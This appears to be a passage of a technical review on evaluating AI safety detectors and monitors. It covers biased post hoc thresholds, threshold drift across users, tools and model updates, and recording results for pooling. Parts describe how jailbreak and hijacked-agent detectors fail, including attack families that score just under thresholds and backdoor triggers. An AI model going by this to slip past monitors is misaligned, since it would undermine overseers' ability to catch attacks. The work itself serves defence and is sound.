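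With 200 people, the bias is about 2 percentage points, roughly half what the formula gives for a worthless test with 100 cases in each class. A smaller bias is expected for a useful test, because only a limited range of thresholds perform nearly as well as the best one, while all thresholds of a worthless test are equally good and any of them can come out best by chance.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, used real patients' scores instead of simulated ones. They combined 100 studies of a nine-question depression questionnaire and treated the 44,503 participants, 4,541 of whom had major depression, as the whole population. A cutoff of 8 points or higher had the best Youden index in that population. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, found the best cutoff in each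 sample, and compared its accuracy in that sample with the accuracy of the 8-point cutoff in the population.

| Participants per sample | Expected cases of depression | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 20 | 4.9 points |
| 500 | 51 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 102 | 1.8 points |

Specificity stayed within one point of its true value. The difference from sensitivity makes sense because only about 10% of participants were depressed. In a sample of 100, each depressed person changes sensitivity by about 10 points, while each of the others changes specificity by only about 1 point. Maximizing the sum of the two therefore mostly exploits chance variation in sensitivity. The same probably happens in tests of AI detectors with a few dozen unsafe cases and thousands of benign ones.

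The comparison probably also understates how much worse the chosen cutoff would perform in use. Levis and colleagues compared the samples' results with those of the population's best cutoff, and a cutoff picked from a small sample will often perform worse than the population's best. They describe an earlier resampling study of another depression questionnaire, in which the apparent best cutoff ranged from 5 to 17 points in samples of 100 people and still ranged from 8 to 13 in samples of 1,000.

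Small samples are common in this field. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies with a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. In 76% of the studies, the best cutoff differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those, the researchers recommended their own cutoff for the population they had studied. Many of these recommendations may reflect noise.

### Post hoc cutoffs in tests of AI detectors

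Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, openly and deliberately chose cutoffs on test data. They gave fourteen open models a request with a photograph or simulated scene and asked whether the situation was safe. For example, a question about camera settings for moving trains is harmless if the person is above a rail yard but dangerous if they are standing on the track. The score was the log odds of "UNSAFE" against "SAFE", and the default threshold was zero, where the two answers are equally likely.

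Qwen3.5-2B rated the scene on the track as riskier than the rail yard, giving "UNSAFE" a relative probability of 26.9% against 8.5%, but labelled both scenes safe. To separate this kind of error from poor ranking, Barrios and Barrios measured how much accuracy rose when they replaced the default threshold with the single threshold that scored highest on the test cases. The median gain across models ranged from 1.7 percentage points on one benchmark to 5.3 on another.

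Part of such a difference will be chance. MSSBench chat, one of the benchmarks, has 1,200 cases, half of them unsafe. If the cases are independent, a worthless detector would gain about 1.8 points there from a cutoff chosen on the same data, compared with a median gain of 4.1 points for the fourteen models. On a set as small as the 88 pairs in Barrios and Barrios's corrected version of the benchmark, it would gain about 4.7 points. They describe the gain as a diagnostic, since finding the cutoff requires the labels. They also report a version in which they chose the cutoff on half of the data and measured accuracy on the other half.

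In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the 1% FPR thresholds on the test data, but they used only the benign steps, so they did not choose thresholds to make the sensitivity look high. However, the measured FPR is 1% by construction, so it does not show how far the FPR would have been from 1% if a developer had set the threshold beforehand on other data.

Goehausen and Sousa's complaint about undisclosed tuning suggests that other papers do the same, but these examples are too few to show how common the practice is. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations. It compares their share of attacks, metrics and tests on new data, but does not list how each one set its threshold.

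In their experiments, Abbasi and colleagues never adjusted a threshold on test data. They set their main threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but at this threshold only 7.6% of its flags would be correct if 2% of sessions were attacks. A threshold tuned on the test set might have given better results, but auditors could not have relied on getting the same results on new sessions.

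A threshold of 0.37 in a methods section could have come from a calibration set or from the test labels, and published papers do not always make it easy to tell which. Arredondo Montero (2025), in *A tailored fit that doesn’t fit all*, reviewed the medical literature on this problem and found that reviewers often rate studies with tuned thresholds as having a low risk of bias. They see a stated threshold and assume the researchers fixed it in advance. This was a narrative review, so it does not establish how often the mistake occurs, but readers of detector papers could easily make it too.

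### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on a separate calibration set and use the test set once. A fixed-FPR threshold needs only benign cases for calibration, so every unsafe case can stay in the test set, but maximizing the Youden index requires unsafe cases too. Suppose a team has 40 unsafe runs and the detector flags 80% of them. Testing on all 40 gives a 95% Wilson interval for sensitivity of about 65% to 90%. If the team sets aside 20 runs for calibration and the detector flags 80% of the rest, the interval is about 58% to 92%. The split makes the estimate less precise but removes the upward bias.

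Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold on the detector's own training data. This avoids holding out separate cases but can introduce a different error. A trained detector often separates the examples it learned from more cleanly than new ones, so a threshold that flags 80% of the training attacks may flag fewer in the test. This error is visible in the test results, so it is less harmful than a bias that makes them look too good.

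Cross-validation uses every case both to choose a threshold and to test one. The researcher divides the data into, say, five parts, chooses the threshold on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. If the researcher also chooses a layer or a prompt, those choices must use only the four parts. In nested cross-validation, the researcher splits the four parts again to compare the options, and uses the fifth only after the choice is final.

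Related cases have to stay on the same side of the split. If the 700 episodes of the SHADE-Arena test were split at random, episodes from all 14 scenarios would probably end up on both sides, and the threshold would be tested on scenarios it had already been fitted to. Abbasi and colleagues cross-validated on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, keeping all runs of the same user task in one part and recalculating the threshold each time.

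Nested cross-validation takes more computing, since each split may require training new probes. It also evaluates the whole procedure, which picks a slightly different threshold in each round, so the developer still has to choose one for deployment. But the variation between rounds is useful, because if the threshold barely changes, tuning can inflate the results only a little. For example, Barrios and Barrios found that unsafe images in MSSBench chat tended to be larger than safe ones, and tested a rule that used only the length of the longest side. In 197 of 200 random splits, the best cutoff on one half was 640 pixels, and the rule was 82.3% accurate on the other half.

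The bootstrap estimates the bias and subtracts it, without setting any cases aside. The researcher draws a sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, picks the best cutoff in that sample and notes its Youden index. Applying the same cutoff to the original data usually gives a lower index. The average difference over several hundred samples is the estimated bias, which the researcher subtracts from the original result. The correction tends to be somewhat too small because each sample contains about 63% of the original cases, so the original data are not a fresh test. The researcher also has to repeat every choice in every sample, including the choice of layer, and draw whole scenarios or runs when cases are related.

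Smoothing the scores before choosing the cutoff can also help. *Estimation of the Youden Index and its associated cutoff point* (2005) compared four methods in simulations. Taking the maximum directly from the data, the most common method, performed worst overall. Smoothing each group's scores with a kernel, which replaces every score with a small bump and adds up the bumps, generally performed best unless the data could be transformed to fit a bell curve well. Leeflang and colleagues found that such methods reduced the bias but worked less well when their assumptions failed. This is a concern for AI detectors because the gpt-oss-safeguard scores that Karne collected clustered so close to 1 that a smooth curve would have described them poorly.

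Registering a plan in advance takes almost no effort. The plan states the detector, layer, prompt, unit of analysis and rule for setting the threshold before anyone sees the test results. Barrios and Barrios registered each of their analyses along with the outcome they expected, and reported the expectations that failed. Registration limits how many options researchers can try and lets readers count them. But if the registered rule is to maximize the Youden index on the test set, the reported result will still be biased, and removing that bias requires separate data or a correction.

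### The case for reporting a post hoc cutoff anyway

Choosing a cutoff post hoc can show whether a detector failed because its threshold was wrong or because it ranks cases badly, which a fixed threshold can't show. If Qwen3.5-2B labels almost everything safe but ranks dangerous scenes above harmless ones, moving the threshold could fix much of the problem. If even the best threshold performs poorly, the developer needs a better detector. For the two models that ranked MSSBench chat best, a threshold chosen on separate halves of the data would have closed 32% to 45% of the gap between their accuracy at ranking pairs and their accuracy at labelling scenes.

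Choosing a threshold on the test data makes a detector look better than it is, so good results are much weaker evidence than bad ones. If a detector misses half of the attacks even at its most favourable threshold, probably no threshold would make it adequate for similar attacks. The bias also makes comparisons between detectors unfair, even when both teams chose their thresholds the same way, if one team tried forty prompts and the other used a single probe, because the team that tried more options benefits more.

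The result can reasonably be called an upper bound if the label specifies that it applies to those test cases, where no threshold would have produced a higher Youden index. On new cases of the same kind, even the best possible threshold will usually do somewhat worse, and on easier attacks the detector could do better. Papers also have to state the label wherever they give the number, because reporting only favourable cutoffs biases pooled results as well as individual studies (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2024, *An empirical comparison of statistical methods for multiple cut-off diagnostic test accuracy*).

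Reporting a cross-validated figure next to the post hoc one gives readers a range for the detector's performance at the best possible threshold. On average, the post hoc figure is too high, and the cross-validated figure is too low because a threshold chosen on other data can't beat the best one except by luck. If the two figures are 0.72 and 0.69, tuning hardly matters. If they are 0.60 and 0.35, the test set is too small to show what the detector could achieve with a well-chosen threshold.

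## Whether a threshold carries over to new data

Even a threshold chosen on separate data gives reliable error rates only for cases like those in the calibration set. When the users, the tools or the monitored model change, the same threshold can produce very different error rates, which is called threshold drift.

A detector can fail on new data because it no longer ranks unsafe cases above benign ones, and then no threshold will make it useful. It can also fail because all its scores have moved up or down, even though it ranks cases as well as before. Resetting the threshold corrects this second problem.

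### How a shift in scores changes the error rates

Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve and the developer sets the threshold for a 5% FPR, which puts it 1.645 standard deviations above the benign mean. If the benign scores rise by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 0.645 above the new mean, and the detector flags 26% of benign cases. If they fall by one standard deviation, it flags 0.4%. In general, when benign scores rise by δ standard deviations,

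new FPR = 1 − Φ(z − δ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the original distance of the threshold from the mean.

When scores rise on new data, the FPR increases by a larger factor if the target was stricter. A rise of one standard deviation multiplies a 5% FPR by about 5, a 1% FPR by 9 and a 0.1% FPR by 18. A rise of half a standard deviation increases a 1% FPR to 3.4%.

The new FPR alone does not show whether the detector has become worse at ranking unsafe cases above benign ones. In the following example, unsafe scores initially average two standard deviations above benign scores, and both have the same spread.

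| Change in scores (one standard deviation) | AUROC | FPR at old threshold | Sensitivity at old threshold | Sensitivity after resetting to 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.92 | 5% | 64% | 64% |
| Both groups rise | 0.92 | 26% | 91% | 64% |
| Both groups fall | 0.92 | 0.4% | 26% | 64% |
| Only benign scores rise | 0.76 | 26% | 64% | 26% |
| Only unsafe scores fall | 0.76 | 5% | 26% | 26% |

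If the false positive rate (FPR) rises from 5% to 26%, a developer cannot tell from that alone whether a new threshold will restore the old performance or cut sensitivity to 26%. If only the unsafe scores fall, the FPR stays at 5%, so a developer who checks only benign data will not notice that sensitivity has dropped.

Both problems can occur together. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two models that read images as well as text, with thresholds set for a 5% FPR. When they moved the probes from MSSBench to VSCBench, another benchmark of requests paired with images, the old thresholds flagged 55% to 80% of benign cases. From VSCBench to MSSBench, the FPR was 1.7% to 13.6%.

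They then reset each threshold using benign cases from the new benchmark. The FPR necessarily returned to about 5% because they measured it on the same cases. But average sensitivity was only 6.4% to 14.4%, compared with 34.4% to 88.9% for probes trained on the new benchmark. Even with thresholds chosen using the test labels, average sensitivity reached at most 14.8%. The transferred probes had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.67, so most of the lost sensitivity was due to the probes ranking cases poorly.

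### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how well thresholds for jailbreak detectors carry over to real users. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, plus the perplexity baseline, which scores text by how improbable it is. They ran the tests on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of the four detectors was a linear probe. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients (the changes that training on it would make to the model's weights) with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect analyses the model's hidden states. MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts, and flags prompts whose nearest neighbours form an unusual pattern.

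The researchers set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied them to 500 prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had sent to a chatbot. MTK's FPR on the ToxicChat prompts was 11.6% on Llama-3, 23.6% on Llama-2, 25.2% on Vicuna and 27.2% on Mistral. If the scores followed bell curves, this would correspond to a rise in scores of 0.45 to 1.04 standard deviations.

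The linear probe, GradSafe and the perplexity baseline also exceeded 5% on all four models, and HiddenDetect did on three. Some excess is likely by chance with only 200 calibration prompts, but most results were above roughly 9%, the most that chance could plausibly explain. When the Dolly thresholds were applied to WildChat conversations, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target.

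A larger calibration set would not have solved this. When the researchers calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples no larger than the Dolly set, its FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Part of the explanation for MTK and the probe is that some of their benign reference data also came from Dolly, so Dolly prompts scored as especially ordinary. This cannot explain the result for the perplexity baseline, which has no reference data and still flagged 12% to 17% of ToxicChat prompts. Real users probably write less predictable text than the people who wrote Dolly's instructions.

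The low thresholds also made the detectors look better at catching attacks. On Llama-2, MTK's average sensitivity over the twelve attack families was 96.5% with the Dolly threshold and 57.0% with a threshold set on ToxicChat. On Llama-3, the figures were 93.3% and 74.2%. A paper that reported a 5% FPR and 96.5% sensitivity for Llama-2 would be correct for Dolly prompts, but the same threshold gives an FPR of 23.6% on ToxicChat prompts.

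### Attacks that score just below the threshold

After recalibration on ToxicChat, MTK's FPR was between 3.2% and 5.4% on the four models. Yet it still missed most attacks in several families that it ranked well, not only SAA on Llama-2:

| Model | Attack family | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Llama-2 | Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Mistral | AutoDAN | 0.925 | 10.8% |
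| Mistral | DrAttack | 0.928 | 12.4% |

If benign and attack scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.918 would give a sensitivity of about 63% at a 5% FPR. Sensitivity can be far lower when a family's attacks have similar scores, as SAA's did on Llama-2. For example, if every attack in a family scored higher than 92% of benign prompts but lower than the top 5%, the AUROC would be 0.92 but the sensitivity at a 5% FPR would be zero.

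The problem extended beyond MTK. For 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a sensitivity below 20%. Other misses came from poor ranking. On Llama-3, for example, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.586 on SAA attacks and caught none of them. With targets of 1%, the highest average sensitivity of any internal detector was 41.6%, for the linear probe on Llama-3.

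Calibrating on the right benign traffic therefore controls false alarms but does not ensure that the detector catches a particular attack. The attackers in these tests used published attacks and did not adapt to the detector. Someone who could probe the detector might find more attacks that stay below the threshold.

### Changing the reference prompts

The scores of detectors such as MTK depend on their reference prompts, so a detector can change even when its code stays the same. Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed, redrew MTK's reference set at random and reset the threshold each time. On Mistral, MTK's sensitivity to SAA attacks ranged from 0% to 100% across draws.

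They also replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with SAA prompts that were not in the test set. The table gives averages over three reference sets, with each threshold reset to give a 5% FPR.

| Model | SAA sensitivity before | After | Average sensitivity to the other 11 families before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
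| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |

When the researchers used ordinary malicious prompts instead of SAA examples, SAA sensitivity stayed at 0.2% on Llama-3 and was 0.9% on Vicuna, so the SAA examples caused the improvement on those two models. But adding them made other attacks harder to catch, and on Mistral it made everything worse. A developer who adds examples of a newly discovered attack should therefore retest the detector on old attacks.

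The random seed in MTK's released code also gave unusually good results. Among about 50 seeds ranked by average AUROC, it came first on three models and second on the fourth. A user who rebuilds the detector with a new reference set should therefore expect somewhat worse results than the published ones. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose the seeds.

### New tools

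Agents face another kind of change because developers keep giving them new tools. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors of hijacked agents, meaning agents that carry out instructions an attacker has planted in a tool's output. Their main dataset, AgentDrift, contains 12,536 synthetic agent runs in five domains (email, banking, web, coding and medicine) that have no tools in common. The researchers trained each detector on four domains and tested it on the fifth, using the threshold that caught 80% of the training attacks.

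One detector was a logistic regression based on how many times the agent used each tool and ten features of its behaviour, such as run length. When the training data included all five domains, the detector's FPR ranged from 12.1% to 32.1% across domains. In held-out domains, the FPR ranged from 50.3% to 72.2%.

The tool counts caused much of this increase. In a new domain, the count for every known tool is zero, which added between 1.65 and 1.90 to the fitted model's log odds for every run and pushed many benign runs over the threshold. The ranking got worse for a separate reason. The weights on the behavioural features had been fitted together with the weights on the tool counts. A logistic regression that used only the behavioural features ranked runs better in all five held-out domains, and its threshold carried over in four of them.

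Hiding tool names from the detectors at test time reproduced the effect without a change of domain. As the share of recognized tools fell from 100% to zero, the combined regression's FPR rose from 19.2% to 65.7%, and the FPR of a neural network that read the sequence of tools rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Randomly hiding 20% of the tool names during the network's training kept its FPR between 5.3% and 7.0% without reducing its accuracy on familiar tools.

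This remedy does not cover every kind of drift. Another detector converted the text of each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so new tool names did not cause missing inputs. It still ranked runs well in held-out domains, with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.959. But its FPR rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three domains, and its sensitivity fell from about 80% to 34.5% in banking and 62.0% in email. Scores moved up in some domains and down in others, so the developer could not have corrected for this in advance by making the threshold slightly stricter.

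### A different benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues also applied the detectors trained on AgentDrift to recorded runs from AgentDojo, 392 benign and 2,294 hijacked. All the detectors separated the hijacked runs from the benign ones at about chance level, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The combined regression flagged 22.4% of the benign runs and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. Its FPR on AgentDrift was 19.2%, so a developer who checked only the FPR would have thought the threshold had carried over well.

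The same types of detector had AUROCs of 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so hijacking was detectable on the new benchmark. The detector that reached 0.996 used only word frequencies. It had an easy shortcut, because five fixed attack phrases occurred in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and none of the benign ones. AgentDrift had its own telltale wording, and learning one benchmark's wording teaches a detector little about hijacking.

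A monitor trained on neither benchmark did much better. AlignmentCheck is a published prompt for having a language model judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. The model is given the tools and their inputs but not the outputs that contain the attacker's text. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These scores may be somewhat inflated, because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it there. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks and definitions of a successful hijack, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused the trained detectors to fail.

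The monitor ranked runs well, but its error rates differed between benchmarks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the monitor's built-in yes-or-no decision flagged 3.8% of benign runs on AgentDojo and 31.3% of runs without a successful attack on AgentDrift. About a quarter of the AgentDrift runs were deliberately difficult, which probably explains some of the gap. The Llama version had low precision at realistic attack rates on both benchmarks.

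### Updates to the model or the detector

A probe reads a particular model's activations, so updating that model can make the probe less reliable even if the users and their requests stay the same. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, had little effect on probes. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights for a new task, often made them unreliable, and some probes were affected much more than others.

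The activations usually still contained the information the probe needed, but the probe's direction no longer matched it. This mismatch can damage the ranking as well as the threshold. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, which requires no labels, sometimes repaired the probe. The paper recommends retesting probes after any change to the weights, trying realignment where needed, and retraining on labelled data only if realignment fails.

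*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* resets the threshold using stored benign prompts, so that the detector's decisions on them match those it made before the model was updated. For example, if the old threshold flagged 100 of 10,000 stored prompts, the developer runs the same prompts through the updated model and chooses a threshold that again flags about 100. This restores the intended FPR only if the stored prompts come from the population on which the developer validated the original threshold. If the developer had validated it on customer requests but stored only curated instructions, matching the old decisions would not restore the intended FPR on customer requests.

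The same paper describes work by Tsatsos, who applied probes trained on four base models to further-trained versions of those models. The probes seemed reusable when judged by AUROC, but at the default threshold they flagged more harmless prompts that sounded alarming on the distilled versions, which were trained to imitate a stronger model's output.

Replacing the language model behind a monitor can have a similar effect. When Abbasi and colleagues switched AlignmentCheck from Llama 3.3 70B to Claude Sonnet 5.5, its FPR on AgentDojo fell from 17.3% to 3.8%, although the AUROC hardly changed. The same switch raised the FPR on AgentDrift from 22.1% to 31.3%. Anyone who uses a monitor through a provider's interface should record the exact model version and recalibrate when it changes.

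### Resetting the threshold on local traffic

Recalibrating on recent, local benign cases is the most direct remedy, and it worked for the FPR in tests by Tehabsim and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. Real traffic from another service is a partial substitute. Thresholds set on ToxicChat carried over to WildChat better than those set on Dolly, though not exactly.

Thresholds may have to be set separately for each type of task. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) detects activated backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker has trained into a model and that a secret trigger sets off. It uses the acceptance rate from speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a smaller model propose tokens for the large one to accept or reject. The large model usually rejects more proposals when a backdoor is activated. But the average acceptance rate for clean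 requests ranged from about 68% for summaries to 83% for mathematics problems. The detector's AUROC was at least 0.965 for chat, mathematics and code, and 0.874 for summaries. A low-acceptance threshold set on mathematics problems would therefore flag too many summaries, even though the detector can still separate clean from triggered requests in both tasks.

Recalibration requires people to confirm that the calibration cases are benign. If unsafe cases are rare, a way to avoid this labelling is to set the threshold on unlabelled traffic so that the share of all cases flagged, the alert rate, stays the same. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled runs from each held-out domain. It reduced the combined regression's average FPR to between 22% and 31%. However, in an analysis that assumed 2% of runs were attacks, the tool-sequence neural network's sensitivity fell to between 12%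 and 27%, because the method could restore the number of alerts but not the network's lost ability to rank runs.

Matching the alert rate also goes wrong when attacks become more common, because the alert rate depends on prevalence:

alert rate = π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · FPR.

The detector from the bell-curve example has a sensitivity of 64% and an FPR of 5%. At a prevalence of 1%, it flags 5.6% of traffic. If a wave of attacks raises the prevalence to 10%, it flags 10.9%. A system that automatically moves the threshold to bring alerts back to 5.6% would lower the sensitivity to about 43% during the attacks, when the detector is most needed.

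### Reweighting old data and watching for shifts

Conformal methods usually assume that calibration and deployment cases come from the same distribution. A weighted version tries to relax this assumption by giving more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the deployment cases. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests this version on four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Leong estimated the weights by training a logistic regression to distinguish calibration cases from deployment cases by their embeddings.

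This reweighting failed without warning for three of the four classifiers. Their embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, so with only a few hundred cases the regression separated the calibration cases from the new traffic perfectly. Every calibration case therefore received the minimum weight. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so the method barely adjusted the threshold.

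Leong measured coverage, the share of cases in which the method's set of plausible labels includes the correct one, against a target of 90%. On one set of real jailbreak prompts, reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Both failed again at 128 dimensions. The calibration cases in these tests were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the results provide little evidence on whether weighting would maintain a 1% FPR as benign traffic changes.

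Leong also tested an alarm for detecting shifts as they happen. It compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In 86.8% of 800 test combinations, the alarm sounded after the shift began and stayed silent on a matching stream with no shift. With a window of 100 scores, it took about 40 cases on average to detect the shift. False alarms occurred in 2.0% to 9.5% of the unshifted streams, depending on the classifier.

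These were large shifts, from benign prompts to mostly harmful ones. In simulated traffic with a small, steady share of harmful prompts, the alarm detected the change reliably only when that share reached about 20%. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, did so at 4%, but took about 930 cases. False alarms also became 5.4 times as common on mixed benign traffic, unless Leong recalibrated the alarm on such traffic.

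Smaller shifts can greatly raise the FPR of a strict threshold. If benign scores are normally distributed and rise by half a standard deviation, a 1% FPR more than triples, but the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions is only about 0.20. Two samples of 100 from the same distribution show a gap at least that large in about one of every 20 comparisons, so an alarm that makes hundreds of comparisons needs a higher limit to avoid frequent false alarms. The alert rate over thousands of cases is probably a better signal of these small shifts, since it nearly equals the FPR when unsafe cases are rare.

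Developers can't tell what caused a change in scores or in the alert rate from the change alone. If alerts triple, reviewers can label a sample of the flagged cases. If almost all are benign, the threshold probably no longer fits the data, and if many are unsafe, attacks may have become more common. A fall in sensitivity is harder to notice, because missed attacks raise no alerts. In 38 of 40 runs of one of Leong's tests, a classifier's own shift alarm failed to detect attacks that made the classifier score harmful prompts as safe. Developers can rerun known unsafe cases through the detector after each change, but this covers only the kinds of attack they have already collected.

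## Collecting results that can be compared

Reviewers who want to pool published results need a question narrow enough that two people would select the same results from the same papers. One example is: "When a language model monitor reads whole runs of a coding agent, what share of the runs with a hidden side task does it flag, at a threshold set in advance to flag 5% of benign runs?" This question specifies the class of detector, the behaviour, the unit (a whole run) and the threshold rule.

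Medical reviewers also describe the ideal trial for answering their question before they grade any study. This step is part of a tool for grading studies of diagnostic tests that Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues introduced in *QUADAS-3* (2026). For a detector, the ideal trial might label every session in a random sample of real traffic and apply a threshold fixed beforehand. Few evaluations will come close to this, but reviewers can record how each one falls short.

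Per-turn and per-run results belong in separate pools, because reviewers can't convert one into the other without knowing how false alarms cluster within runs.

### What to record

For each result, the reviewer needs a record like this one, for an invented evaluation:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | Language model monitor, with exact model version and prompt |
| Monitored model | The agent's model and version |
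| Behaviour and unit | Hidden side task, whole runs |
| Threshold | Set to flag 5% of 1,000 separate benign runs |
| Unsafe cases | 400 runs with a side task in the agent's instructions |
| Benign cases | 600 runs of the same user tasks without one |
| Labels | From the instructions; people checked 100 runs |
| Training data | None from the same source as the test data |
| Results | Sensitivity 0.80, precision 0.90 |

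If a paper doesn't explain how the researchers set the threshold, the entry should read "not stated". A guess would hide the omission, which is one of the main reasons to distrust a result.

A paper may report several thresholds, and each needs its own row. Shim (2022), in *Meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy studies with multiple thresholds for data integration*, collected 34 rows from 13 studies of prostate cancer tests. Each row gave the study, the cutoff, and the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. For pooling methods that accept only one row per study, Shim kept the cutoff with the highest Youden index, which makes the choice post hoc even if the original researchers had fixed their cutoffs in advance. Keeping the row closest to the threshold rule in the review question is safer.

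Evaluators should record counts of zero as zero, without adjustment. A detector that catches 20 of 20 unsafe runs misses none, and its sensitivity of 100% has no finite logit. The software that Shim describes can therefore add 0.5 to each count, which changes the sensitivity to 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. Other methods don't need this adjustment, but they do require the original counts.

### Rebuilding the four counts

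Many papers publish rates without counts. In the invented evaluation, a sensitivity of 0.80 on 400 unsafe runs means 320 true positives and 80 false negatives. A precision of 0.90 means that these 320 runs are 90% of everything the monitor flagged. It therefore flagged about 356 runs, about 36 of them benign, which gives an FPR of 6%. In general,

FPR = sensitivity × (unsafe cases / benign cases) × (1 − precision) / precision.

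Rounding makes the result slightly uncertain. Any number of false positives from 34 to 37 would give a precision that rounds to 0.90 here. The uncertainty is greater at strict thresholds. If the reported precision were 0.99, there could be 2, 3 or 4 false positives, so the FPR could be anywhere from 0.33% to twice that.

The class sizes also have to be those of the test set. If a paper gives the size of the whole dataset but tests on a fifth of it, counts rebuilt from the full size will be five times too large, and the evaluation will get too much weight in the pool, though the rebuilt rates may still be right.

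*Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* rebuilt missing tables from sensitivity, specificity and class sizes, but many tests were reported with too few figures to do this.

A single summary figure is never enough. These three results have the same F1 and the same balanced accuracy to two decimals, but their FPRs differ by a factor of up to ten:

| Unsafe flagged (of 400) | Benign flagged (of 600) | Sensitivity | FPR | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
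|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8 | 75% | 1.3% | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 320 | 36 | 80% | 6.0% | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 352 | 80 | 88% | 13.3% | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Two figures can be enough if the paper gives sufficient decimals. With known class sizes, accuracy gives the total number of errors, and

true positives = F1 × errors / (2 × (1 − F1)).

In the middle row, an accuracy of 0.884 means 116 errors, and an F1 of 0.847 then gives 321 true positives, one more than the actual count. If the paper had rounded these figures to 0.88 and 0.85, the number of true positives could be anywhere from 314 to 368.

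A reviewer can't recover an operating point from AUROC alone, because AUROC doesn't depend on which threshold the researchers used, and curves with the same area can have different shapes. If the paper prints the ROC curve, though, the reviewer can read approximate operating points off it.

If the detector and the test data are public, reviewers of AI detectors can run the detector again, save the scores and apply the same threshold rule to every dataset. Medical reviewers rarely have this option. Rerunning the detector takes computing time, but it is more reliable than reconstructing counts from rounded rates.

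### Datasets with only one kind of case

Many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets, reduced to 17 by merging two similar ones. Six of them were entirely malicious and five entirely benign. Sensitivity can be measured only on attacks and FPR only on harmless prompts, so none of these 11 datasets gives both. Accuracy equals sensitivity on the malicious datasets and specificity on the benign ones, so an average accuracy over all 17 mixes different quantities.

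Reviewers can pair a set of attacks with a set of harmless prompts if the same detector ran on both at the same threshold. But the choice of harmless prompts affects the FPR, and the detector may have learned to recognize the datasets instead of the attacks. If all the emails in the training data are benign, for example, a probe can do well by recognizing emails. Fomin trained a classifier on the monitored model's activations to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

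Fomin measured how much such shortcuts inflate results by holding out one whole dataset at a time. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912. The gap was 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contained both classes, so single-class datasets were not the only cause. Testing on a dataset's official split can also inflate results. On six datasets with such a split, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points higher than when the probe was trained without any data from that dataset. The record therefore needs an entry for training data.

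If a paper tests five sets of attacks and one set of harmless prompts, pairing each attack set with the harmless one creates five rows that contain the same false positives. Merging the attack sets into one row avoids this but hides the differences between sets. A reviewer can also pool only the five sensitivities and make no claim about the false positive rate.

### Evaluations that are not independent

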